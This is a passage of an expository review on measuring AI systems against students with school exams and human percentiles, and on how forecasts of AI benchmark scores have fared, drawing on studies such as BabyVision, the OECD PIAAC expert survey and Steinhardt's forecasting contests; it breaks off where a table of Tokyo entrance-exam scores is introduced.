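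Leaving out images can also distort comparisons between grades. Many Kangaroo questions for younger children rely on pictures and puzzles, while those for older children rely more on algebra. Leaving out the pictures therefore removes more of the younger children's test, and may overstate how well a model has mastered the lower grades.

New York's science marks include laboratory work, which better image reading doesn't replace. A language model that only answers questions has not shown that it can set up an experiment or take a careful measurement. A fair report would list a score of 95% for the written, text-only part and no score for the rest.

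### Compared with whom?

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated US bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that this rank fell when GPT-4 was compared with other groups of test-takers.

An invented exam shows how large such a fall can be. Suppose 1,000 people take it in winter, 600 pass, and an AI system outscores 900 of them, placing it at the 90th percentile of all candidates. The system beat all 400 who failed, so it beat 500 of the 600 who passed and is at the 83rd percentile of that group. In summer the candidates are stronger, so 700 of 1,000 pass and the same score beats only 750. The system is now at the 75th percentile of all candidates and the 64th percentile of those who passed.

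All four ranks are correct, but they are useful for different questions. The people who passed are the right group for comparing the system with new lawyers, because the others can't practice. For a claim about grade level, the right group is everyone in that grade. Many well-known exams don't provide that comparison, because only some students take them. The AIME is an extreme case. Its contestants are already strong at math, so a system that matched the average contestant would be far above the average high-school student.

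Studies that collect their own human scores often have worse problems. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that studies often used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different questions, and reported no margin of error. Romero and colleagues add that the "humans" in a comparison are often graduate students, the researchers' collaborators or people hired online.

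Even the careful GSM1k study had a small human sample. Fourteen people had 15 minutes for each set of problems and solved an average of 4.1 from the older GSM8K and 4.4 from the new GSM1k. This is enough to show that the new problems weren't drastically harder, but not to rule out a difference in difficulty of a few percent, which is about the size of the drop in many models' scores. As a second check, Zhang and colleagues gave both sets to two older models that couldn't have learned from GSM8K, and found little difference.

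National school exams largely avoid the problem of small samples because thousands or millions of students take them. But the students and models may not have answered the same questions, as in the Italian comparison.

### Tools, attempts and effort

Whether a difference in testing conditions is unfair depends on what the score is for. A family choosing a homework helper wants to know how well it works with all its usual tools. A claim that an AI system has matched a student needs conditions close to the student's, or at least a clear statement of how they differed.

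Letting a model reason at length seems fair, because students also get time to think. In Sapenov and Savelka's PISA test, GPT-5.1 scored almost 17 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than with reasoning off. Most of that gain came at the lowest setting, where it scored 93.7%. The highest setting added only two more points, although the model wrote more than six times as much. With reasoning off, repeating each question in the prompt raised the score by about five points, to 84.2%. A student would hardly gain that much from seeing a question printed twice, so a single score with reasoning off is an unreliable measure of what a model can do.

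Scores based on repeated attempts need more careful interpretation. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 solutions to each problem, then choose the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored 38%. After looking at some of the unselected solutions, a judge estimated that models would have scored below 10% without this selection. The procedure took far more work than a student could do in the exam, but the model received no outside help, and a user willing to pay for 32 solutions could use the same method.

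Some researchers instead count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. But someone has to identify the correct attempt, and students don't have that help in an exam. The average over several separate attempts is much better for comparing models with students, and MathArena uses it for contests with short answers.

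Whether a tool is fair depends on what the exam is meant to test. Claude used Python to check two answers on the Korean exam. Python would make a test of mental arithmetic pointless, but it matters less when the hard part is working out what to calculate. MathArena now gives models Python because people doing mathematics with AI also use Python.

Time limits favor AI. The free version of ChatGPT answered the 28 English reading questions on the Korean exam in about ten seconds, while some students lose marks because they run out of time. The AI's speed is useful, but part of its lead over those students comes from their reading speed rather than their comprehension.

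Marking errors can instead lower the score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they checked, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and marking mistakes. As a result, the published scores substantially understated what the best models could do. If 4% of an answer key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 96%.

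## Whether AI finds hard what students find hard

Suppose an AI system and the typical eighth-grader both get 60% on a complete eighth-grade exam that the system has never seen. Calling the system an eighth-grader in that subject still assumes that anyone who has mastered eighth-grade work has also mastered fourth-grade work, and that anyone who scores like an eighth-grader can do the other things eighth-graders do. Both assumptions hold well enough for students that people rarely notice they are making them.

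### Why the assumption works for students

Schools teach skills in a fixed order, sometimes because the later skill depends on the earlier one, as algebra depends on arithmetic, and sometimes only by convention. Students don't need to read a clock face to do algebra, but they learn to years earlier, so a teacher who sees a student solve an equation can safely assume that the student can read a clock.

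School scores also predict what students do later. DeChane, Nomi and Podgursky (2025), in *The Predictive Power of Standardized Tests*, followed 264,590 students in Missouri from eighth grade until five years after high school. The state sorts eighth-grade scores into four bands, of which the top two count as grade level or better. These are the results for math:

| Eighth-grade math score | Attended college | Earned a four-year degree |
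|---|---|---|
| Below basic | 18% | 1.5% |
| Basic | 37% | 8% |
| Proficient | 58% | 22% |
| Advanced | 74% | 45% |

The gap was even wider in reading, where about 43% of advanced readers earned a four-year degree, compared with fewer than 1% of those in the lowest band.

Even so, more than half of the advanced math students had not earned a four-year degree by the end of the study. Among boys with advanced math scores, 39% of white students and 23% of Black students earned one. DeChane and colleagues also estimated that four-year degrees would rise by 55% if every student reached at least the proficient band. That estimate assumes that the score causes the degree. But a high score at 14 often accompanies regular attendance, help at home and a habit of finishing work, which may help a student finish college whatever the score. An AI system with the same score has none of this background,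 so the Missouri figures don't apply to it.

### Do models do better on questions for younger children?

If skills came in the same order for AI, a model would do best on the questions for the youngest children. Hou, Ao and colleagues (2024), in *E-EVAL*, tested this with 4,351 multiple-choice questions from Chinese homework and practice exams. Here are five of the 15 models:

| Model | Primary school | Middle school | High school |
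|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 89.3% | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 87.3% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 79.6% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 58.2% | 48.8% |

The top three models, all Chinese, did better on middle-school questions than on primary-school ones. All three missed a primary-school question about which of four children ran a race fastest. The times were 106 seconds, 1 minute 15 seconds, 92 seconds and 1 minute 50 seconds, and the models chose the child who took 92 seconds, although 1 minute 15 seconds is only 75 seconds. Yet the same models correctly ordered two logarithms and a cube root by size.

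Hou and colleagues suspect that developers left very simple material out of the training data, assuming that a model that learns the advanced material will pick up the simple material too. That is possible, but they didn't test it. The gaps are only two to four points, and the primary-school set has just 537 questions and lacks subjects such as history and geography that the middle-school set includes. All 15 models also did better on primary-school questions than on high-school ones, so the expected order broke down only between neighboring levels.

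In the Italian tests, Puccetti and colleagues found that models were somewhat better at first- and second-grade math than at math for later grades, but no model's accuracy differed by as much as ten points between any two grades. The order is expected, but the differences are surprisingly small, since a tenth-grader who took all of those tests would surely do much better on the second-grade one than on the tenth-grade one.

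*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI models did better on problems for older students than on problems for younger ones. It tested the models on all 840 problems from the 2020–2024 Math Kangaroo contests, which have a separate exam for each pair of grades. GPT-4o got 42.5% right on the exam for grades 1 and 2 and 50% on the exam for grades 11 and 12. Gemini-Pro rose from 26% to 41%. Cherian and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the foundations for younger children's problems.

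Their own breakdown by type of problem suggests a simpler explanation:

| | Grades 1–2 | Grades 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with a picture | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-4o on problems with a picture | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o on text-only problems | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-4o on all problems | 42.5% | 50% |

GPT-4o did worse on the older students' problems of both types. Its overall score rose only because the older students' exam has far fewer pictures. If the exam for grades 1 and 2 had had the same mix as the one for grades 11 and 12, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% on it. (That figure is rough, because the younger exam had only 13 text-only problems.)

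Text problems mostly got harder for AI as the grade level rose, as they do for students. OpenAI's o1-preview, which took only the text problems, solved every one for grades 1 to 4 and between 85% and 92% of those for higher grades. On picture problems, grade level made hardly any difference. GPT-4o did about as well on those for six-year-olds as on those for 17-year-olds.

The models' ranks among the children who entered the 2024 contest were similarly uneven. Claude 3 Sonnet was at the 71st percentile among first-graders, the 8th among sixth-graders and the 73rd among ninth-graders. Each exam has only 24 or 30 problems, so luck explains some of the variation, but a child's rank would be very unlikely to vary this much from grade to grade.

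### Tasks for very young children

If pictures are the main exception, tests made up only of simple visual tasks should show it most clearly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. The tasks include finding two identical shapes, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

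Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the average three-year-old. This is as close as anyone has come to giving AI a "visual age", but the evidence is thin because it comes from 20 questions and 20 children of each age, all from one school. The three-year-olds also did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that children of that age solve such tasks effortlessly.

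Scores have risen quickly since then. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in mid-2026 to describe its model of that name, gives BabyVision results for five newer models that could use Python. Claude Fable 5 got 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Some of the gain may come from Python, which can enlarge part of an image or count its pixels. Python added about 2 to 10 points on three other visual tests in the same table, and roughly doubled the scores on a fourth. Even if it added 20 points on BabyVision, the best score would still have risen by about 20 points in half a year without it.

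A forecaster would have reason to doubt that AI had gone from age three to nearly adult vision in that time, because *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published the same summer, reports a very different result for some of the same models. Its 85 questions involve tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 was the best of six models, with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Adults find this test about as easy as the first one, on which Claude Fable 5 nearly matched them.

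Researchers who write tests like these look for tasks that people can do and models can't. A low score is good evidence that such a gap exists, but it doesn't show how common these gaps are among everyday tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is more useful for that because it covers a broader range of tasks. It gave a model credit for a task only if the model succeeded on all four attempts. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text tasks and between 64% and 89% on tasks that involved images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 8 points lower when images were involved, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower. Weak vision is no longer common to all the leading systems, but it remains a serious problem for some of them.

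*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) offers part of an explanation for these failures. The team studied a Qwen model that divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each square into one unit of input. They placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten squares long and had the model count them. With fewer than ten shapes, the model was right at least 93% of the time. With ten it was right 27% of the time, and with more than ten it was never right. The ten units still contained the correct count, since a simple statistical classifier could read it from them every time. The model seems to count by moving along one square per object, and this fails once several objects share a square.

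School grade levels would not predict two of the team's results on counting. A child finds counting 12 shapes only slightly harder than counting nine, but this model went from almost certain success to no chance of success, and the number of shapes at which this happened depended on the size of the image. In the other result, a model counted three stripes on a shoe that had four, then counted correctly when the whole photograph was enlarged.

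Clock reading, which a teacher can take for granted in an algebra student, shows the same gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may well do better, but AI reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics before it could read clocks as well as people do, whereas students learn to read clocks first.

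Few studies have compared AI models directly with children. According to *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares the two on several kinds of cognitive task, earlier studies lacked human data covering a range of both ages and tasks. Researchers have also often changed the task for AI. Psychologists use picture books to test whether children understand other people's beliefs, but most such tests for language models are text only. Given the results above, removing the pictures may remove the part that AI finds hardest.

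### Differential item functioning

Test developers already have a method for finding questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability, a property called differential item functioning. They match test-takers by total score, then compare how often each group got a given question right. Without the matching, a stronger group would find every question easier, and the comparison wouldn't show which questions were unusually hard for one group.

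Here is an invented example from the 40-question science test. Every student and every chatbot in the table got 24 questions right in total.

| Question | Students who got it right | Chatbots that got it right | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the wearing away of rock called? | 60% | 90% | 1.8 easier for chatbots |
| Which of these two plants will grow taller? | 60% | 60% | None |
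| What temperature does the thermometer in the drawing show? | 80% | 30% | 2.2 harder for chatbots |

The students and chatbots have the same total score, but they earned it on different questions. Suppose next year's exam has ten more questions like the third and ten fewer like the first. The students' expected score would rise by two points to 26, while the chatbots' score would fall by six to 18. Someone comparing the two years would conclude that AI had fallen well behind, even though the chatbots hadn't changed.

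On text-only Kangaroo problems for grades 11 and 12, the students in Cherian and colleagues' study averaged 65.9% and GPT-4o scored 66.2%. On problems with pictures, the students averaged 65.2% and GPT-4o scored 32.9%. The picture problems were about 1.4 logits harder than the text problems for GPT-4o, but almost no harder for the students. GPT-4o's "level" among high-school students therefore depended mainly on how many of the contest's problems had pictures.

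This compares averages for two broad types of problem. A full analysis would compare GPT-4o, question by question, with individual students who had the same total score. It would probably find more differences, because even within the visual tasks, the order of difficulty is different for models and people. Among the BabyVision tasks, adults did worst at working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube, scoring 78%, and made no mistakes in counting stacked blocks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42% on the cubes and only 20.5% on the blocks.

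Comparing two groups of students makes sense because each has many members, but a single AI model is one test-taker, and different models may not form a natural group. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly got different questions right. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on one line-following task on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. A question found to be "hard for AI" may therefore be hard only for the models in the study.

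When developers find such a question in a student test, they can remove it. Removing the picture problems would allow a fair comparison between GPT-4o and the high-school students on text problems, but the result would no longer reflect math as students practice it.

### What an exam score predicts about an AI's work

The second part of the assumption is that a score indicates what the test-taker can do outside the exam. The Missouri study tested this for students by looking at their outcomes nine years later. For AI, the nearest equivalent is checking whether the models with the highest exam scores also do best on tests that imitate real work.

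The results in *Kimi K3* allow a small check of this kind. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions on which experts in the field average about 70%, according to Romero and colleagues. GDPval-AA and JobBench measure how well a model carries out work tasks. GDPval-AA rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players, so only the differences between ratings matter.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (exam) | GDPval-AA v2 (work) | JobBench (work) |
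|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1 | 1736 | 45.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 1686 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.5 | 1491 | 38.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 1747 | 57.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2 | 1510 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0 | 1593 | 48.4 |

Exam scores have a correlation of about 0.4 with GDPval-AA scores and about zero with JobBench scores. Both figures are very imprecise because they come from only six models. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 tied on the exam, but Kimi K3 was 16 points ahead on JobBench and scored 42 to GPT-5.5's 14 on SWE-Marathon, a software engineering test. Some of these differences may arise because the models didn't all work through the same software.

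Exam scores can still predict some things about AI. All six models score within about three points of one another on GPQA Diamond, and scores that barely vary can't predict much. The Missouri scores would also look useless if the researchers had studied only students within three points of the top. A model that got 40% on GPQA Diamond would very likely do worse at work tasks than any of these six. The exam can separate weak models from strong ones, but the strongest models, whose abilities people most want to know about, have nearly reached the maximum score, as they have on school exams.

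Test scores and performance on realistic tasks differ in level as well as in ranking. Romero and colleagues cite studies in which models beat people on academic tests but did worse on more realistic tasks, and one 2025 evaluation in which the best AI agents reached only 50% to 70% of human performance. These results are already old for AI, but the Kimi K3 table still shows models scoring above 90% on the exam and below 60% on JobBench. The two percentages aren't in the same unit, but a reader who knew only the exam score would probably not guess the JobBench score.

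One likely reason is that an exam question contains nearly everything needed to answer it and has a single right answer. Someone doing a job often has to find out what the task is, notice when something has gone wrong and keep going for hours. Schools know from long experience how students manage outside exams, but some of what people learn about one AI model no longer applies to the next.

### Should anyone use human tests on AI?

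Sühr and colleagues (2025) answer no in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They argue that a psychological or educational test is calibrated on a particular human population, and that nobody knows what it measures in anything outside that population until someone has checked. They consider it a basic error to treat a language model's score as evidence of a human trait such as intelligence. They also point to contamination, cultural bias and the fact that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a score.

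Romero and colleagues, by contrast, accept that many comparisons between AI and humans are poor, but want to improve them by building scales for AI from human results. Such scales make sense only if difficulty means something similar for people and machines. They acknowledge that a critic might call this assumption wishful thinking, but reply that human and AI errors correlate, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

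Their main evidence is a 2024 study in Nature by Zhou and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. It used tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted step by step, such as addition, which gets harder with more digits to carry, and anagrams, which get harder with longer words. As the tasks became harder for people, the models' success rates fell along the same kind of S-shaped curve that the Rasch model assumes.

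The Kangaroo study seems to contradict this. Cherian and colleagues compared the share of children who solved each problem with whether a model solved it, and found only weak correlations. For GPT-4o they ranged from −0.09 to 0.17 in grades 1 to 8 and from 0.20 to 0.26 in grades 9 to 12. But a single student's correlation would also be low, because one test-taker's right and wrong answers are very noisy. If 65% of students solve the average problem, and the share varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical student's answers would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the share of students who solved each problem. By that standard, GPT-4o was not far from a typical student in the high-school grades, but much less like one in the lower grades, where most of the problems have pictures.

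The two studies are compatible if the same problems are harder for people and models within a type of task, but not across types. A longer addition is harder than a shorter one for both people and models, but the difficulty of counting blocks compared with solving an equation can be completely different for each. In Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classes, models tended to miss the same NAEP questions as real students, which also supports some shared difficulty, though the researchers had told the models to play students.

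Even a strong correlation between what students and models find hard wouldn't justify the grade label. Zhou and colleagues also found no range of tasks so easy that the models could be relied on to make no mistakes. Larger, more heavily trained models improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and they more often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have declined to answer. A model could get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, so it would find the same questions harder that students do. But a teacher who skips the fourth-grade material because a student can do eighth-grade math is counting on much better than 90% accuracy on that material. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes in text, but the results on images suggest that the problem remains in some areas.

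Sühr and colleagues are right that a human test needs new evidence before its usual interpretation applies to AI. Every result in which a model excels at a hard task and fails an easy one supports this. But their conclusion that people should stop using human tests goes further than this evidence supports. "The system answered 92% of these exam questions correctly" is a criterion-referenced claim about the questions, and it can be true and useful whether or not the system resembles a student. An exam that students have taken also allows a comparison with them that a new, AI-specific test would not.

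Romero and colleagues' reply is well supported for narrow tasks such as addition, but much less so for a whole school subject. It is also hard to refute, because whenever human and AI errors fail to match, a defender can say that the measure of difficulty wasn't good enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the measure in advance, using only people's results, and then test whether it predicts new models' errors on kinds of tasks that weren't used to choose it.

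## How forecasts of test scores are made and how they have fared

Forecasters predict AI test scores mainly by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it, or by asking experts what AI will be able to do by a certain date. Neither method has a good record with AI, and they tend to fail in different situations.

### Extending a curve

Suppose the best AI score on a test rises from 50% to 70% in a year. A straight-line forecast would then give 90% the next year and an impossible 110% the year after.

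The usual remedy is to convert the scores to logits, extend the line, and convert the results back to percentages. A score of 50% is 0 logits and 70% is 0.85, so the forecaster adds 0.85 a year. The forecast is then 1.69 logits, or 84%, next year and 2.54 logits, or 93%, the year after. This method keeps the forecast below 100% and fits the Rasch model, in which a steady rise in logits is a steady rise in ability if all the questions are equally hard. However, AI systems don't necessarily gain ability at a steady rate.

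Wrong answer keys change the end of the curve. If 4% of the key is wrong, the curve should level off at 96%. To allow for this, the forecaster divides each score by 0.96 before converting it to logits, and multiplies the forecast by 0.96 at the end. (This assumes that the system never gives the same wrong answer as the key.)

| | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in logits | Logits, with 4% of the key wrong |
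|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| This year | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| In two years | 110% | 93% | 91% |
| In three years | 130% | 97% | 94% |

By the third year, the ordinary logit forecast is higher than the score a system would get by answering every question correctly. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty questions may then mistake the shortfall for a slowdown in AI progress. A system that scored 98% on this test would have matched some of the wrong answers in the key, either by luck or because it had seen the key.

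The ceiling also makes the curve harder to fit. Near the top of a 40-question test, one more right answer can raise a system's estimated ability by 0.7 logits, which is most of a year's progress in this example. Once every new system scores between 97% and 100%, curves that imply very different rates of progress fit the scores about equally well.

Scores from Japan show how much the choice of scale matters. LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has given ChatGPT the country's Common Test for university admission since 2024. In the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo humanities program usually take, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. A straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of 116% for 2026. A straight line in logits gives 98%, only one point too high, although it implies that ChatGPT would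 lose about a third fewer marks than it did. One good forecast from two earlier scores is weak evidence for the logit method, which fails badly on another test described below.

### Asking experts: the OECD and the adult skills test

The most detailed exercise in expert judgment used PIAAC, the OECD's test of adult skills. In 2016 and 2021, the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer each of the test's literacy and numeracy questions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023) reports the results of both rounds.

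About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took PIAAC between 2011 and 2018. Its questions imitate everyday tasks, such as finding a fact in a job posting or working out a budget. The same levels, from "below Level 1" to Level 5, describe how difficult a question is and how skilled an adult is. An adult in the middle of a level gets about two-thirds of that level's questions right.

In 2021, 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in 2016, rated 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions. The OECD told them to imagine a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. For each question they chose 0% (AI can't do it), 25%, 50% (maybe), 75%, 100% (AI can do it) or "don't know". They then saw how the group had voted and discussed the results for four hours. They could change their ratings afterward, but none of them did.

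The OECD turned the ratings into a score by majority vote. It counted ratings of 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", and ignored the other answers. A question counted as one AI could answer if more than half of the remaining experts said yes. AI's score was the percentage of such questions, excluding those with no majority either way.

This rule can turn a small difference of opinion into a large difference in score. Suppose six of the 11 experts say yes to every question and five say no. AI's score is 100%. If one of the six switches to no, the score drops to 0%, although the share of experts saying yes has fallen only from 55% to 45%.

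By the experts' majority vote on each question, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions in 2021, up from 55% in 2016. The average adult gets 50% right, the typical adult at Level 3 gets 67%, and the typical adult at Level 4 gets 86%. Only about one adult in ten is above Level 3. The experts mostly agreed on literacy, with 78% of those who said yes or no in the majority on the average question, though a fifth of all answers were "maybe" or "don't know".

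### The split over numeracy

The experts' votes put AI's numeracy score at 66%, compared with 57% for the average adult. AI's score was 14 points lower than in 2016, which would mean that AI had become worse at everyday math in five years. The OECD called this result implausible.

The 11 experts had disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who were just as divided. Of the 15 experts, five thought AI could answer hardly any of the questions, and four thought it could answer nearly all. Two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 in literacy.

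Much of the experts' disagreement was about what they were rating. One question showed a salesperson's mileage log and asked how much the company owed her for her last trip. Some experts said a system trained on many similar tables could answer it. Others said no because they were considering whether a single system could answer this question and all the others, including those with maps, graphs and photographs.

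In 2016, Vasile Rus of the University of Memphis estimated that AI could answer 70% of the numeracy questions. In 2021 his estimate was 2%, and he explained that he was now assuming a more general system. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University raised his estimate from 51% to 98% over the same period. AI's numeracy score fell when the OECD counted every expert's votes, but rose when it counted only those of the six experts who took part both times. On Level 3 questions, for example, the score based on those six experts went from 54% to 93%.

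### The forecasts for 2026

In the 2016 round, three of the experts also made forecasts for 2026, and in the 2021 round the whole panel did. The table shows the share of the harder questions that a majority thought AI could answer.

| Questions | In 2016, as judged then | In 2021, as judged then | In 2026, as forecast in 2016 | In 2026, as forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
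| Literacy, Levels 4–5 | 20% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 82% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Levels 4–5 | 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

On numeracy, the three early forecasters were among the most skeptical members of the 2016 panel. They expected AI to solve 40% of the hardest numeracy questions in 2026, while the full panel thought it could already solve 75%. There are only six questions at that level, so a few votes make a large difference.

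The 2021 forecast that AI would be able to answer every question in both tests by 2026 is less bold than it sounds. If every expert had given AI a 75% chance of answering each question, they would have expected a score of about 75%, but the majority rule would have produced a forecast of 100%. The forecast also had a deadline but no earliest date, so it would count as correct even if AI had reached full marks in 2023 and the experts had badly underestimated how fast it would improve.

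Nobody seems to have published a test of a recent AI system on the PIAAC questions, so the evidence on the forecast is indirect. The OECD has since rated AI systems released up to the end of 2024 on a new five-level scale of capabilities, but that is a different measure. The literacy forecast is very likely close to correct. The best models of late 2025 got about 96% of text-only PISA questions right, and in November 2026 Claude answered all 28 English reading questions it was given from South Korea's entrance exam.

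The forecast for numeracy is less certain because many of the questions use images. One question is how many bottles are in a package, and in the 2016 round the experts gave it their lowest rating because the packaging hides many of the bottles. On the picture questions that Haller and colleagues took from PISA, the best model, from 2024, got 71%. Newer systems read images much better, although some still fail at simple counting. The strongest systems seem likely to score well over 90%, but they may not get every question right.

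### The forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The OECD's experts were forecasting their own later judgments as much as any test result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that could be checked against actual scores. People on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of math contest problems without answer options, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

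In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, for which they predicted 52%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

Almost all of the rise on MATH came from Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the forecast closed. If it had published a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecast for a single date can be right or wrong by luck, so measuring how many years early or late the score arrived is more useful. This score arrived about three years earlier than the forecasters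 expected.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so the group saw only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026. A lack of skill or incentive therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the Hypermind forecasters' errors, although the prizes were small and a participant later complained that Hypermind's software had limited how wide a range people could give.

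The forecasts were much closer on the contest's two other benchmarks. AI scored 75.3% at recognizing actions in videos, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%, and 66.6% at recognizing images altered to fool it, slightly below the forecast of 70.4%.

### A better second year

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own, with the best scores at that time, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt made his predictions in July 2022, just after Minerva. He slightly overestimated the MATH score, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated the MMLU score, which fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did a little better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed again on MMLU, where their middle estimate in July 2022 was 72.5%, almost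 14 points too low.

Extending a curve would have overestimated that year's MATH result by more than 20 percentage points. The score had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in less than a year, and another rise of that size, measured in either percentage points or logits, would have taken it to about 93%. Using logits keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't correct the error of treating a single jump as a trend.

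Steinhardt did better by listing the ways systems might improve, estimating how many points each could add, and judging how likely each was. Afterward he checked his reasons as well as his numbers. He guessed that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and another eight from training it on step-by-step solutions with correct answers. He subtracted one point because GPT-4 was probably trained on less mathematical text. He had foreseen most of these changes, but he had forgotten that larger models also tend to be trained on more data, and that a new system can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He judged his reasoning on MATH to be "good but not great".

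The result also depended on the contest's rules. The team that scored 69.6% had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that let it write and run code. A forecaster who understood the technology but misread the rules could therefore have been off by about 15 points. Readers of Steinhardt's review debated whether such a score should count in future rounds. One pointed out that a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, while another argued that a forecast of what AI can do should include its tools.

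### Superforecasters and experts

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of these were about AI test results, including a reading test called QuALITY. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

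| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. General doubt about new technology doesn't explain this, since both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, for example. The superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

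According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024 because they had not taken Minerva into account. The experts may have done better partly because they heard of Minerva in time. Knowing the latest result can matter more than general forecasting skill when a score has just jumped by more than 40 points.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This supports forecasting by extending trends, but most of the questions weren't about AI. Many concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a program that assumes current trends will continue usually does well on such questions.

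### The University of Tokyo

Japan's Todai Robot project made the opposite mistake. The National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to build a program that could pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, or Todai, by 2021. The project stopped in 2016 without reaching that goal.

Ten years later, ChatGPT did better on the exam than any student. LifePrompt tested it on the 2026 exams, and Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that it got full marks in mathematics. It had failed in LifePrompt's 2024 test. Tokyo Weekender gives the scores next to the best ones among successful applicants:

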